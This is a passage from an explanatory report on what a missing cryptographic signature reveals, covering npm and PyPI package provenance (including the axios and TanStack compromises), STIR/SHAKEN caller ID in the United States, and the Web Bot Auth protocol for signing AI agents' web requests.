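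The Lisbon hotel controls only its own website. It can refuse unsigned agents, but it can't certify their operators or watch how they behave on other sites, and it has no complete list of the honest ones. A traveller whose agent is refused also can't override the decision, whereas a Mac owner who trusts an unsigned application can override Gatekeeper and accept the risk.

SmartScreen is easier for a website to imitate. The hotel can keep a record for each key and ask unfamiliar visitors for confirmation, but it would build up those records slowly because it sees far fewer bookings than Microsoft sees downloads. A company that runs agents on its own servers is in a position more like Microsoft's with drivers, because it can give every agent a key and block any unsigned request before it leaves the network.

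## Software packages: a missing provenance record as an alarm

A developer's signature on a finished program also covers code that the developer took from other people. Much of that code comes in packages, ready-made components that volunteers and companies publish on registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many projects pick up new versions automatically, so an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can reach thousands of programs within hours. Most releases don't come with a signed record of their origin, but a missing record can be a warning sign if the package normally has one.

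### How a release gets its record

A maintainer can publish a package by hand, using a password or an access token, a long string that serves as a password. Many maintainers instead use an automated build system such as GitHub Actions, which belongs to GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm. The build system follows a set of instructions, called a workflow, to fetch the source code, build the package and upload it.

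With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry in advance which workflow may publish the package. At each release, the build system proves to the registry that it is running that workflow. If the details match, the registry gives it a short-lived credential with limited permissions, as Datadog Security Labs explains. The project no longer needs a long-lived token that someone could steal.

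The build system can also sign an attestation about the release, which npm calls provenance. The attestation names the source repository and the workflow, and can identify the exact version of the source code. The signing service Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the workflow's identity, so the maintainer has no private key to protect. The registry publishes the attestation alongside the package. PyPI (2024) found that nobody could verify many of the older signatures on its files, so it checks attestations on upload and rejects any that fail. A new PyPI file therefore has either a valid attestation or none.

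### About half of popular packages have one

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined release histories up to September 2026 and counted the packages with a signed record on at least one release. The PyPI figures below pool three of the paper's samples, as the npm figures do.

| Packages that release regularly | Share with a signed record | Highest possible likelihood ratio of absence |
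|---|---|---|
| npm, popular | 51% | 2.1 |
| npm, random | 26% | 1.3 |
| PyPI, popular | 48% | 1.9 |
| PyPI, random | 26% | 1.3 |

The ratios use shares of packages in place of shares of releases, which makes them somewhat too high. Coverage of all packages is probably lower than in the samples, which include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of all uploads that year had an attestation. Adoption has grown quickly since November 2024, when, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, only 20 of the 360 top packages had uploaded one. Still, packages without a record are ordinary on both registries.

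### What happened to axios

Axios is a package that lets programs send and receive data over the web, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. In March 2026, attackers posing as a company founder invited its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. In Saayman's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message then said that something on his computer was out of date, and the update he installed was malware that gave the attackers remote access.

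On 31 March, the attackers used his npm account to publish version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 at about 01:00. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) found that 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0. The attackers had added only a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which downloaded malware during installation.

The npm registry's data confirm that 1.14.1 lacked the usual provenance record. They list GitHub Actions as the publisher of 1.14.0, with a trusted publisher, but Saayman's account as the publisher of 1.14.1, with a new email address and no trusted publisher. Saayman said the older 0.x line still relied on a long-lived token, and the maintainers' own 0.30.3 had no provenance record either. The missing record was therefore unusual for 1.14.1 but normal for 0.30.4.

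Outsiders first detected the attack at about 01:00, some 40 minutes after it began. Desimone, of the security company Elastic, found the malicious release with a prototype that uses AI to read the changes between versions. Elastic reported it to the axios project at 01:50, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic releases detections for the Axios supply chain compromise*. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity also filed three public reports, and someone using the hijacked account deleted the first two. Another axios maintainer contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15 according to the maintainers, or at about 03:40 according to Datadog.

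The missing trusted-publisher record, which StepSecurity called "a critical forensic signal", helped investigators see how the attackers had published the release. But npm had accepted both versions without the record. VentureBeat noted that npm had no check to reject a release without provenance from a project that normally has it.

### How much a broken habit adds

The registry-wide ratios in the table are at most about 2, but Santos-Grueiro's data give a much higher rough estimate for packages with a history of provenance. Of 18,225 stable npm releases in his samples, about 2,000 carried provenance from a repository that the project had used before. Another 83 had weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package, and nearly all of these had none. If all 83 were legitimate, legitimate coverage (g) among packages with a history of provenance was about 96%. One package accounted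 for 66 of the 83, and without it coverage was about 99%.

For harmful coverage (b), Santos-Grueiro examined every npm malware advisory about a hijacked package from April 2023 to September 2026. Of 4,229 malicious versions, up to 507 lacked evidence that an earlier release had. Another 119 came through the project's own trusted publisher. This puts b at about 19% or more, and the likelihood ratio of absence at about 20 if g is 96%, or 80 if g is 99%.

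Most versions that lack their package's usual provenance record are still harmless. GitHub says npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day. At that rate, the 4,229 malicious versions were about one in 9,000 of all those published over the period. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises this to about one in 450, and a ratio of 80 to about one in 110. Those odds would justify a closer look or a day's delay, but not an accusation.

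Investigators had more evidence in the axios case. The account's email address had changed, the new dependency was 22 minutes old, and Trend Micro found no matching commit, tag or release in the project's GitHub repository. Willison (2026) considered a missing GitHub release a useful warning sign in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*. However, someone who publishes by hand from a stolen account will often leave out both the provenance and the GitHub release, so the second absence adds little once the first is known. A verifier therefore can't simply multiply the two likelihood ratios.

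### A setting that refuses the release, and its false alarms

In November 2025, pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, introduced an optional setting called "no-downgrade". With this setting on, pnpm refuses to install a release that ranks below an earlier one. Releases from a trusted publisher rank highest, then those with provenance alone, then those with neither (pnpm, 2025).

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. These include both axios releases, because pnpm compares 0.30.4 with the 1.x releases published before it, and all eight from the August 2025 compromise of Nx, another npm package. Nx had an established record of provenance, and the rule would have flagged none of its legitimate releases within 90 days of the attack. For axios, it would have flagged two legitimate releases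 over the same span.

In a live test with pnpm version 10.29.3, the setting blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. One release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a package that compares version numbers, published a security fix as version 7.5.2, with provenance. A month later, a maintainer copied the fix by hand to the older 6.x line as version 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm blocks 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover", even though it is a genuine security fix.

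Lapses are fairly common when counted by package. Of 188 packages on npm and PyPI that had ever attached a provenance record to a stable release, 19 (10%) later published a stable release without one. A lapse can keep triggering alarms for a long time, because pnpm blocks that release and every later one until the package attaches a record again.

aube's *Trust policy downgrades* describes the same check in another package manager and lists other innocent causes. A maintainer may take a shortcut that skips the usual workflow, or a company's local copy of the registry may leave out the record. The developers of aube exempt 12 packages by default, including semver, and call the list a "wall of shame". Until recently, npm contributed to the problem by allowing only one trusted-publishing configuration per package, so some maintainers kept a token for releases that it didn't cover. GitHub's *Multiple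 trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of this limit in September.

Users can reduce false alarms by exempting particular releases or skipping the check for old ones, as pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains. When Santos-Grueiro exempted releases more than 30 days old, no popular package failed, and failures among the recently updated ones fell from 77 to 19. Exempting an entire package is riskier, and 290 of the 4,516 public projects that had turned the setting on did so for at least one package. Anyone who exempted axios this way after pnpm blocked the legitimate 0.30.3 would also have allowed the malicious 0.30.4.

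Another user had asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version, which would have allowed semver 6.3.1. A pnpm maintainer objected that a thief with a stolen token can publish under any major version. Axios 0.30.4 would have passed the narrower comparison because it had the same evidence as 0.30.3.

Waiting before installing new releases stops more attacks and doesn't rely on signatures. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. The no-downgrade rule would have caught the other five. Recent versions of pnpm wait a day by default, but still install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the version requirement.

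Python users have fewer automatic checks of this kind. Python's standard lock file, which records the exact releases a project uses, can include attestation data. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, argues that users would then notice something odd if an attacker uploaded a release directly.

### When the malicious release has valid provenance

The no-downgrade rule can flag an attack only if the package already had a provenance record, which was true of 17.5% of the hijacked packages in the advisories. Attackers can also learn to supply the evidence the rule checks for, and Santos-Grueiro estimates that doing so could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it. For 13 of these, provenance from any repository would have been enough, even one the attacker controlled, because pnpm checks only that the evidence exists.

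On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and all of them carried valid provenance. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for build systems, reconstructed the attack:

1. The attackers proposed a code change to the project, and one of TanStack's workflows automatically ran their code with the project's privileges.
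2. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code took the build system's identity token from memory, then used it to sign and publish the packages.

The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service. They proved that the packages had come through this pipeline, so investigators knew where to look and a stolen maintainer password was an unlikely explanation. But they could not prove that the pipeline had run only the code TanStack intended. The packages would not have set off an alarm for missing provenance, and they would also have passed a stricter check for the expected repository and workflow.

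GitHub's log contained a different warning sign. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared while they were running. SLSA points out that an alert for this combination could have exposed the attack within minutes. npm provenance meets Build Level 2 of the SLSA standard. Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, because it also requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

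### What a registry can do

GitHub calls the loss of trusted publishing a "valuable signal" that the community investigates, but its main changes to npm in 2026 didn't include blocking releases that had lost it. It has warned that even a 1% false-positive rate in its malware scans would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. A provenance check that often raised false alarms would cause similar disruption.

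The changes GitHub did make concern accounts and approval. Since May, maintainers have been able to require a person to approve each release with a second login factor. Since June, GitHub has blocked important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after their email address changes. This block might have delayed the axios attackers, though they could have avoided it by not changing the address. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that the strongest protections, including trusted publishing, are still optional and unevenly adopted.

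A project can also promise to publish only through its build system, much as a domain can promise to authenticate all its mail. According to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, an axios contributor complained after the attack that npm had no way to enforce such a promise. By October, Santos-Grueiro reported that npm packages could refuse uploads made with a token. In his reconstruction, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases for which the attacker had only a token, but none of the 21 from hijacked accounts, which include the two axios releases. An attacker who controls the account may also be able to turn off such protections. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends that registries delay changes to a package's publishing rules and record them in a public log, so that users have time to react.

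## Caller ID: partial signing of telephone calls in the United States

Caller ID displays the number that a call appears to come from, and fraudsters can fake it. Unlike npm or Windows, the American telephone network has no single owner who could require signatures, and more than 10,000 phone companies have registered with its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress therefore required signing by law, with a first deadline in 2021. Five years later, by one vendor's count, only about 55% of calls arrive with a signature.

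### One call, three levels

Suppose the traveller lives in Chicago, and their bank phones to ask about a card payment to the Lisbon hotel. The bank's phone company, called the originating provider, sends a message through the network to set up the call. If the company uses SIP, the protocol for internet-based calls, it adds a signed record to this message. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, the record contains the provider's name, the caller's number and an attestation level of A, B or C. The message also gives the location of the provider's public key, which the traveller's phone company, the terminating provider, uses to check the signature. The scheme is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of standards behind it.

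The levels describe how much the originating provider knows:

- **A:** it put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** it put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the number. The bank may have got its number from a different phone company.
- **C:** it can't vouch for the customer, usually because the call came from another company, for instance one abroad.

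The bank does not sign its calls. As *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out, the signature authenticates only the phone company, and the level is that company's own claim. An A means the company says the number is genuine.

### The mandate and its exemptions

The TRACED Act of December 2019 required phone companies to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave companies with 100,000 or fewer lines until June 2023, but moved the deadline up to June 2022 for those without their own network facilities, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. It later extended the duty to gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the country, and to the first company that receives an unsigned call from an originating provider. Terminating providers must check the signatures and refuse calls from companies not listed in the FCC's Robocall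 Mitigation Database, where each company describes what it does to prevent illegal calls.

The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) reports that two hardship exemptions remained in December 2025. Neither accounts for many missing signatures. One covers companies that can't obtain the token they need to get a certificate. The FCC found 338 companies claiming it, about 3% of filings in the database, and judged that most had given the wrong reason or too little detail. The other covers small satellite providers, and nine claimed it. Resellers that don't control the necessary equipment are also exempt, but the company that puts their calls on the network is supposed to sign for them.

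A much larger gap comes from older equipment. The law gives companies a continuing extension for the parts of their networks that can't handle SIP, and this equipment can also remove signatures that other companies added.

### How an honest call loses its signature

If the bank's call crosses one of these older links, the signed record is lost, even if every other link could carry it. Mailing lists cause a similar problem in email, but there the recipient still sees a broken signature. The traveller's phone company sees no signature and can't tell whether there ever was one. The next company on the route can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it didn't originate the call. A call that the bank's provider signed at A may therefore arrive at C or unsigned.

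*Spoofing Against Spoofing* reports that in the early years of the mandate, originating companies signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet-based calls, but only 15–24% of the calls that terminating companies received had valid signatures. Only the second figure matters for what can be inferred from a missing signature.

Phone companies often choose the cheapest route for a call, which may include an older link. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* that some providers sign calls and then deliberately use older links to hide their identity. These providers can claim to follow the rules while investigators lose the record of who signed. A coalition of debt collectors' and consumer groups told the FCC that scam calls are sent over these routes to avoid blocking. If so, harmful calls lose their signatures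 more often than legitimate ones, which makes a missing signature somewhat more suspicious.

Engineers have developed a way around the older links, described in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025). The originating provider sends the signed record over the internet, separately from the call, and the terminating provider retrieves it there. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed to examine such methods and perhaps require one, though the FCC still regards replacing the old equipment as the best solution. Carriers' associations objected. According to TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN*, the wireless industry group CTIA argued that these methods would delay the replacement. The Competitive Carriers Association said many of its members want to finish replacing their equipment but can't, because some large carriers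 obstruct internet-based connections with them.

### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has seen. Its monthly figures, which the FCC relies on, come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products, so they may not represent the whole network. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, although the legal duty to sign stayed in force throughout.

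With 54.8% of calls signed, a missing signature could multiply the odds of harm by at most about 2.2, even if no harmful call were signed. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, which raises this limit to about 6.7, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers were signed, which lowers it to about 1.2. If the traveller's phone company treated unsigned calls from both groups alike, it would mostly penalise people for using a small carrier.

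### Robocall rates by signature status

*Robocalls* (Nassar, 2026) explains that the FCC defines a robocall as a call made with an autodialler or one that plays a recorded or artificial voice. This includes a pharmacy's prescription reminder, which may be legal and welcome, but not a call that a fraudster dials by hand. TransNexus doesn't explain how it identifies robocalls in its figures. A high robocall rate in its data therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of fraud, or even of unwanted calls.

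TransNexus gives robocall rates for each attestation level and for "all calls", but not for unsigned calls. If "all calls" includes unsigned ones, subtraction gives their rate. The table's last column shows how much each status multiplies the odds that a call is a robocall.

| Status on arrival, August 2026 | Share of calls | Share that are robocalls | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at A | 33.8% | 1.6% | × 0.49 |
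| Signed at B | 5.7% | 3.8% | × 1.2 |
| Signed at C | 8.0% | 7.8% | × 2.6 |
| Signed, level not reported | 7.3% | Assumed 2.9% | – |
| Unsigned | 45.2% | About 3.6% (derived) | × 1.1 |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% | – |

The table has a fourth row because the shares for the three levels add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%. If the remaining signed calls have the same average robocall rate as the others, about 50% of robocalls and 55% of other calls arrive signed, and the likelihood ratio of absence is about 1.1. If none of the remaining calls are robocalls, the ratio is 1.3. If they have the same robocall rate as C-level calls, it is 0.86, so a missing signature would be slight evidence that a call is not a robocall. If TransNexus uses "all calls" to mean only signed calls, the ratio can't be calculated from its data.

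The level of a signature is more informative than its presence. An A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, while a C more than doubles them, so on these figures a call signed at C is about twice as likely to be a robocall as an unsigned one. This makes sense, because companies use C for calls they know little about, including those from abroad. A filter that checked only for a signature would favour C-level calls over unsigned ones.

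Older robocall rates are much higher but follow the same order. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* reports that around 2022, about a quarter of B-level calls and a third of C-level calls were robocalls. The difference from the 2026 rates is too large to interpret without knowing whether both counts defined robocalls the same way.

Tracebacks, in which an industry group follows a suspected illegal call back to its source, provide a rough check that doesn't depend on TransNexus's definition. ZipDX, a conferencing company active in the FCC's proceedings, reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* gives a share of 70% for outgoing calls. If honest callers' providers signed calls at that rate, the ratio at the start of the route would be about 1.2, which is also close to 1, though the two percentages come from different years and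 different sets of calls.

### When the signature itself is false

Some evidence suggests that unsigned calls may be less likely than average to be illegal. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level attestation. If that is a share of all illegal calls, at most 52% were unsigned. About 62% of all calls arrived unsigned that September, so the likelihood ratio for a missing signature would be at most about 0.84. If Numeracle counted only signed illegal calls, its figure can't be used to estimate how many illegal calls were unsigned.

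A phone company that gives an A to a call with a faked number is making a false statement. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The traveller could easily have received one of these instead of the real call about the Lisbon payment. In 2024, the FCC found that a company called Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that faked both their number and the voice of President Biden. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer could use the numbers.

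Carriers also often give an A carelessly. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. Callers can also earn an A without deserving much trust. NCLC (2026), a consumer law centre, notes that they can rent numbers for a short time, which makes the caller ID accurate but misleading.

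With likelihood ratios this close to 1, a terminating provider has no good reason to block or label calls just because they are unsigned. On the main estimate from TransNexus's data, blocking all the unsigned calls in a set of 100,000 calls would stop about 1,600 of the 3,200 robocalls, along with about 43,600 other calls.

The signatures still help identify the companies behind the calls. The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet calling companies, cites FCC figures that attribute 90% of illegal calls to just 45 providers. A terminating provider can keep a record for each signer, as mail providers do for authenticated domains. Among the ten signers with the highest robocall rates in TransNexus's August data, 69% of C-level calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of all C-level calls. These ten gave 71% of their calls an A, so their names are a far better warning than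 the level they chose. Using signatures this way also fits the FCC's 2022 decision, reported by INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two associations of competing carriers, to assess STIR/SHAKEN by how well it authenticates caller ID.

### Should phone companies block unsigned calls?

In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring terminating providers and most companies along the route to block any call with an American number that reaches them over SIP without a signature. Calls that arrive over older links would be exempt, as would emergency and other public safety calls. Gateway providers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad.

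This rule would come with two others. The first would bar companies from deliberately sending a call over an older link when they could use one that preserves the signature. The second would require any company that received an unsigned call over an older link to sign it, at level C, before passing it on over SIP. If everyone complied, no SIP call between American companies would be unsigned, so the FCC considers any unsigned one "presumptively unlawful".

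The proposal, like Chrome's exception for private sites, separates senders who can't comply from those who can. But a missing signature would show only that a phone company had broken the rules, possibly without the caller's knowledge. If the rules led to 99% of legitimate calls and 90% of robocalls on SIP links being signed, a robocall would be 10 times as likely as a legitimate call to be unsigned (a likelihood ratio of 10). But with robocalls at 3.2% of all calls, only about a quarter of the blocked calls would be robocalls. The FCC asks how many legitimate calls its rule would block and whether it would drive dishonest companies to use only older links.

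Commenters disagree about how soon to block unsigned calls. Somos, which manages telephone numbers, wants the industry to increasingly treat calls that show an American number but lack a valid signature as unauthorised spoofing, and to prohibit them. The Voice on the Net Coalition accepts blocking unsigned SIP calls from companies with a proven record of abuse. It opposes a broader requirement until no legitimate calls pass through the older equipment, and wants callers to have a quick way to get wrongly blocked calls restored. It says phone companies already block or mislabel lawful calls and leave callers with no meaningful remedy.

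The FCC acknowledges that companies already label legitimate calls as spam or block them because their signatures were lost. The same can happen to forwarded calls that arrive without the right technical information. A business can sometimes change its phone company or routing, but many people who rely on a particular service can't.

Relay services for deaf people are one example. With a video relay service, a deaf person uses sign language with an interpreter, who speaks to the other person on the call. Convo, a video relay provider, says it can't get the token it needs to sign calls itself, and that its phone company intends to mark its users' calls with a C. Convo fears that this low rating will cause other companies to block the calls or label them as spam. Other relay services report that companies have treated their calls as unsigned or threatened to do so. The government certifies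 relay services, and they must verify who their video relay users are, so they often know more about their callers than an ordinary phone company does. The FCC has asked whether relay services should be able to get tokens, or whether their calls should receive an A by default, and whether fraudsters could exploit such a rule.

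## Web Bot Auth: signed web requests from AI agents

Operators of AI agents can sign their agents' web requests using a voluntary protocol called Web Bot Auth. No regulator requires this, whereas the FCC requires phone companies to sign calls. The protocol comes from Cloudflare, whose servers filter traffic between many websites and their visitors. Meunier (2025), who works at Cloudflare, announced the first drafts in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted the current draft, which he wrote with Sandor Major of Google, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta already sign some of their agents' requests, but most web traffic is unsigned, and the draft tells websites not to infer anything from a missing signature.

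### One signed request

Suppose the traveller's agent looks up the Lisbon hotel's room prices before booking, and the agent's operator owns the domain agent.example. The agent's software adds three headers (lines of information that come before the content) to its web request.

| Header | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the operator publishes its keys, here agent.example |
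| Signature-Input | A list of the parts that the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks it as Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | The signature itself |

At a minimum, the signature covers the hotel's domain and the Signature-Agent entry. The operator's public keys are in a directory, a file at a fixed path on agent.example. The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the request in four steps:

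1. It reads the headers and can ignore any signature without the right tag, which may serve some other purpose.
2. It looks for a key with the right fingerprint among those it has stored for agent.example. If it finds none, it can download the directory.
3. It uses the key to check the signature against the covered parts, and makes sure that the signature hasn't expired.
4. It attributes the request to the directory's address, which it can then log, limit, allow or block.

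In the second step, the verifier must look up the address and the key together. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example, wait until the hotel has stored it, and then sign a request with that key while naming agent.example. The hotel would find a matching key and wrongly blame the operator of agent.example. Meunier and Major point out that this operator could neither notice nor stop the fraud, because the hotel never fetches the directory at agent.example.

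Since the address identifies the agent, an operator can replace the agent's keys without losing its reputation. If a key leaks, the operator's only remedy is to delete it from the directory. Verifiers continue to accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

The signature in the draft's sample request lasts about three hours, within the recommended maximum of 24. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). An agent can also limit a signature to one page or one type of request, so a thief could do less with a copy. Meunier and Major left this optional, along with signing the request body, because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

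The hotel can also ask for a signature by answering an unsigned request with an error, and an agent with keys can then sign and try again. This would rule out one innocent explanation, that the agent could have signed but didn't know the hotel wanted it to. But a human guest's browser would just show the error, so the hotel can use this method only on visitors it already believes are agents.

### What a valid signature leaves open

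A valid signature links a request to a domain but doesn't reveal who operates the agent. When the hotel downloads the directory, the encrypted connection shows that whoever controls agent.example vouches for the key. That could be a company the hotel has never heard of, or a dishonest one. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles OpenAI's and sign every request correctly, just as phishing sites get valid certificates for lookalike domains.

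One request may also involve several companies. Meunier and Major describe a user, Alice, whose agent works through another company's remote browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. By checking both, a website can conclude that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the protocol can't yet express that.

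Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs all its browser traffic with one key. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. Until then, AgentCore signs a fraudster's requests with the same key as an honest start-up's. This raises harmful coverage (b) without any forgery or theft, and any record the hotel keeps for the key mixes good customers with bad ones. Meunier and Major advise against sharing a key among unrelated agents for similar reasons.

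The hotel also can't tell from the signature whether the agent is harmless or whether the traveller approved the booking. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, deliberately excludes authenticating the person behind an agent and tracking the reputation of particular bots.

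### What the draft says about unsigned requests

The passage on unsigned requests first appeared in Meunier and Major's version of 6 August 2026, and the working group kept it. Meunier and Major note that most requests carry no signature. In their view, a verifier can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a program or a person, or whether the sender has anything to hide. They add that the draft neither requires websites to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives them grounds to do so.

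They compare a missing signature to a failed attempt to download a key directory. If agent.example goes offline, every website whose stored copy of the directory has expired loses the ability to check that operator's requests at about the same time. The agents' behavior hasn't changed. A website that treated the failure as a sign of guilt would turn away thousands of honest visitors because agent.example was down.

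Whether a missing signature is evidence of something wrong depends on how much harmless traffic is signed. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and Rijo puts the share at 57.4% of requests. Suppose a website receives 100,000 requests, 43,000 from people, whose browsers don't sign, and 57,000 from software. In this example, all the people are harmless, while 1% of the automated requests (570) are harmful and never signed.

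| Honest automated requests with a signature | Unsigned requests that come from people | Unsigned requests that are harmful | Unsigned automated requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 87% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 97% | 1.3% | 50% |

The second column contradicts part of the passage. Once most honest software signs its requests, a missing signature is good evidence that the visitor is a person. As Meunier and Major say, a missing signature is almost no evidence of anything at 3% coverage, which is close to what the AI Agent Index suggests for agents at the end of 2025.

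They are close to right about harm at any level of adoption, provided the website can't tell people from software. Even if every honest automated request carried a signature, people would still not sign, so legitimate coverage (g) for the whole site could not exceed about 57%, and the likelihood ratio of absence could not exceed about 2.3. If the website knows from other signs that a visitor is automated, as in the last column, a missing signature is weak evidence of harm at 50% coverage but makes harm as likely as not at 99%.

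The claim also fails for requests made in the name of an operator that signs all its requests, even if few other operators sign theirs, as the example of ChatGPT Agent showed.

### A rule to keep signing voluntary

The passage makes more sense as a rule of conduct. Elsewhere in the draft, Meunier and Major write that agents are free to sign or not, and that websites are free to decide how to treat the result. They say an operator that prefers to stay anonymous should not use the protocol. The charter also requires the working group to consider effects on the openness of the web, and it excludes work on distinguishing people from bots that don't participate.

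A standard that encouraged suspicion of unsigned visitors could start the loop between adoption and suspicion, and make signing compulsory in practice without anyone having decided that it should be. Under the passage, a website such as a hotel's may still refuse unsigned agents, but it can't cite the standard as its reason. This argument for the passage holds at any level of coverage.

However, Meunier and Major's statement about unsigned requests is hard to reconcile with the draft's introduction, which proposes that operators sign every request their bots make. As more operators did so, the statement would become less accurate for traffic that a website knows to be automated. The DKIM standard for email avoided this problem by telling receivers what not to do about a missing signature, without denying that it could be evidence. Google could later require authentication without contradicting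 a claim about what unsigned mail means. The same approach would work here, and the group has time to change the wording. Its draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the group has missed its April 2026 target for sending the main specification for final review.

### Who signs and who checks

The AI Agent Index found that one of 30 products signed its requests at the end of 2025, while six identified themselves as Chrome. Several large operators have since started signing, though some sign only a small part of their traffic.

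| Operator | Date | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 or earlier | Every outbound request from ChatGPT Agent |
| Amazon | September 2026 or earlier | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore |
| Google | May 2026 or earlier | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Meta | About 12 October 2026 | A relatively small number of requests from its Muse agent and a search crawler |

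Cloudflare or Rijo had described OpenAI and Amazon as signing by the dates given for them. Google's date is that of its guidance for websites. Meta made no announcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed the signatures in his company's traffic data and inferred that Meta was testing them. Muse runs on Meta's servers, browsing and shopping for people, and had not identified itself to websites before the signatures appeared.

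OpenAI and Google both sign requests from their agents, but a missing signature means something quite different for each. If Google signs a tenth of Google-Agent's genuine requests, a missing signature raises the odds that a request in its name came from an impostor by a factor of at most 1.1. If 99.9% of ChatGPT Agent's genuine requests arrive with a valid signature, the factor can be up to 1,000. Google advises websites to rely mainly on network addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement. Neither Google nor Meta promises to sign every request, so neither has a signing policy that email and HTTPS providers would consider strict.

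A count of products also leaves out the services behind them. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category for signed agents in August 2025, and its first members were ChatGPT Agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two remote browser suppliers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. A browser supplier that starts signing can add signatures to the traffic of many small developers at once, much as Squarespace brought HTTPS to small websites. Rijo also names Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that support the protocol.

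Cloudflare validates signatures across its whole network, so individual websites don't have to. DataDome has added a check for Meta's signatures, and the security company HUMAN has built tools around OpenAI's. Web Bot Auth has therefore largely avoided the problem of nobody signing requests because nobody checks the signatures. The protocol allows an agent and a website to begin without any earlier contact, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified.

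There appears to be no published figure for the share of agent requests that are signed. The closest is a claim in a newsletter from TinyFish, a vendor, that verified agents made up about 84% of identified AI browser traffic in June 2026. This can't serve as g, because Cloudflare's *Verified bots* accepts several methods of validation, so a verified bot may not sign its requests. The denominator also leaves out unidentified agents, which can inflate the share.

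A website can make better estimates from its own logs. If the hotel records which bookings came from agents, which of those carried a valid signature, and which ended in a disputed payment, it can estimate g and b for its own customers. The estimates would still leave out agents that the hotel mistakes for people.

### Should websites be able to demand a signature?

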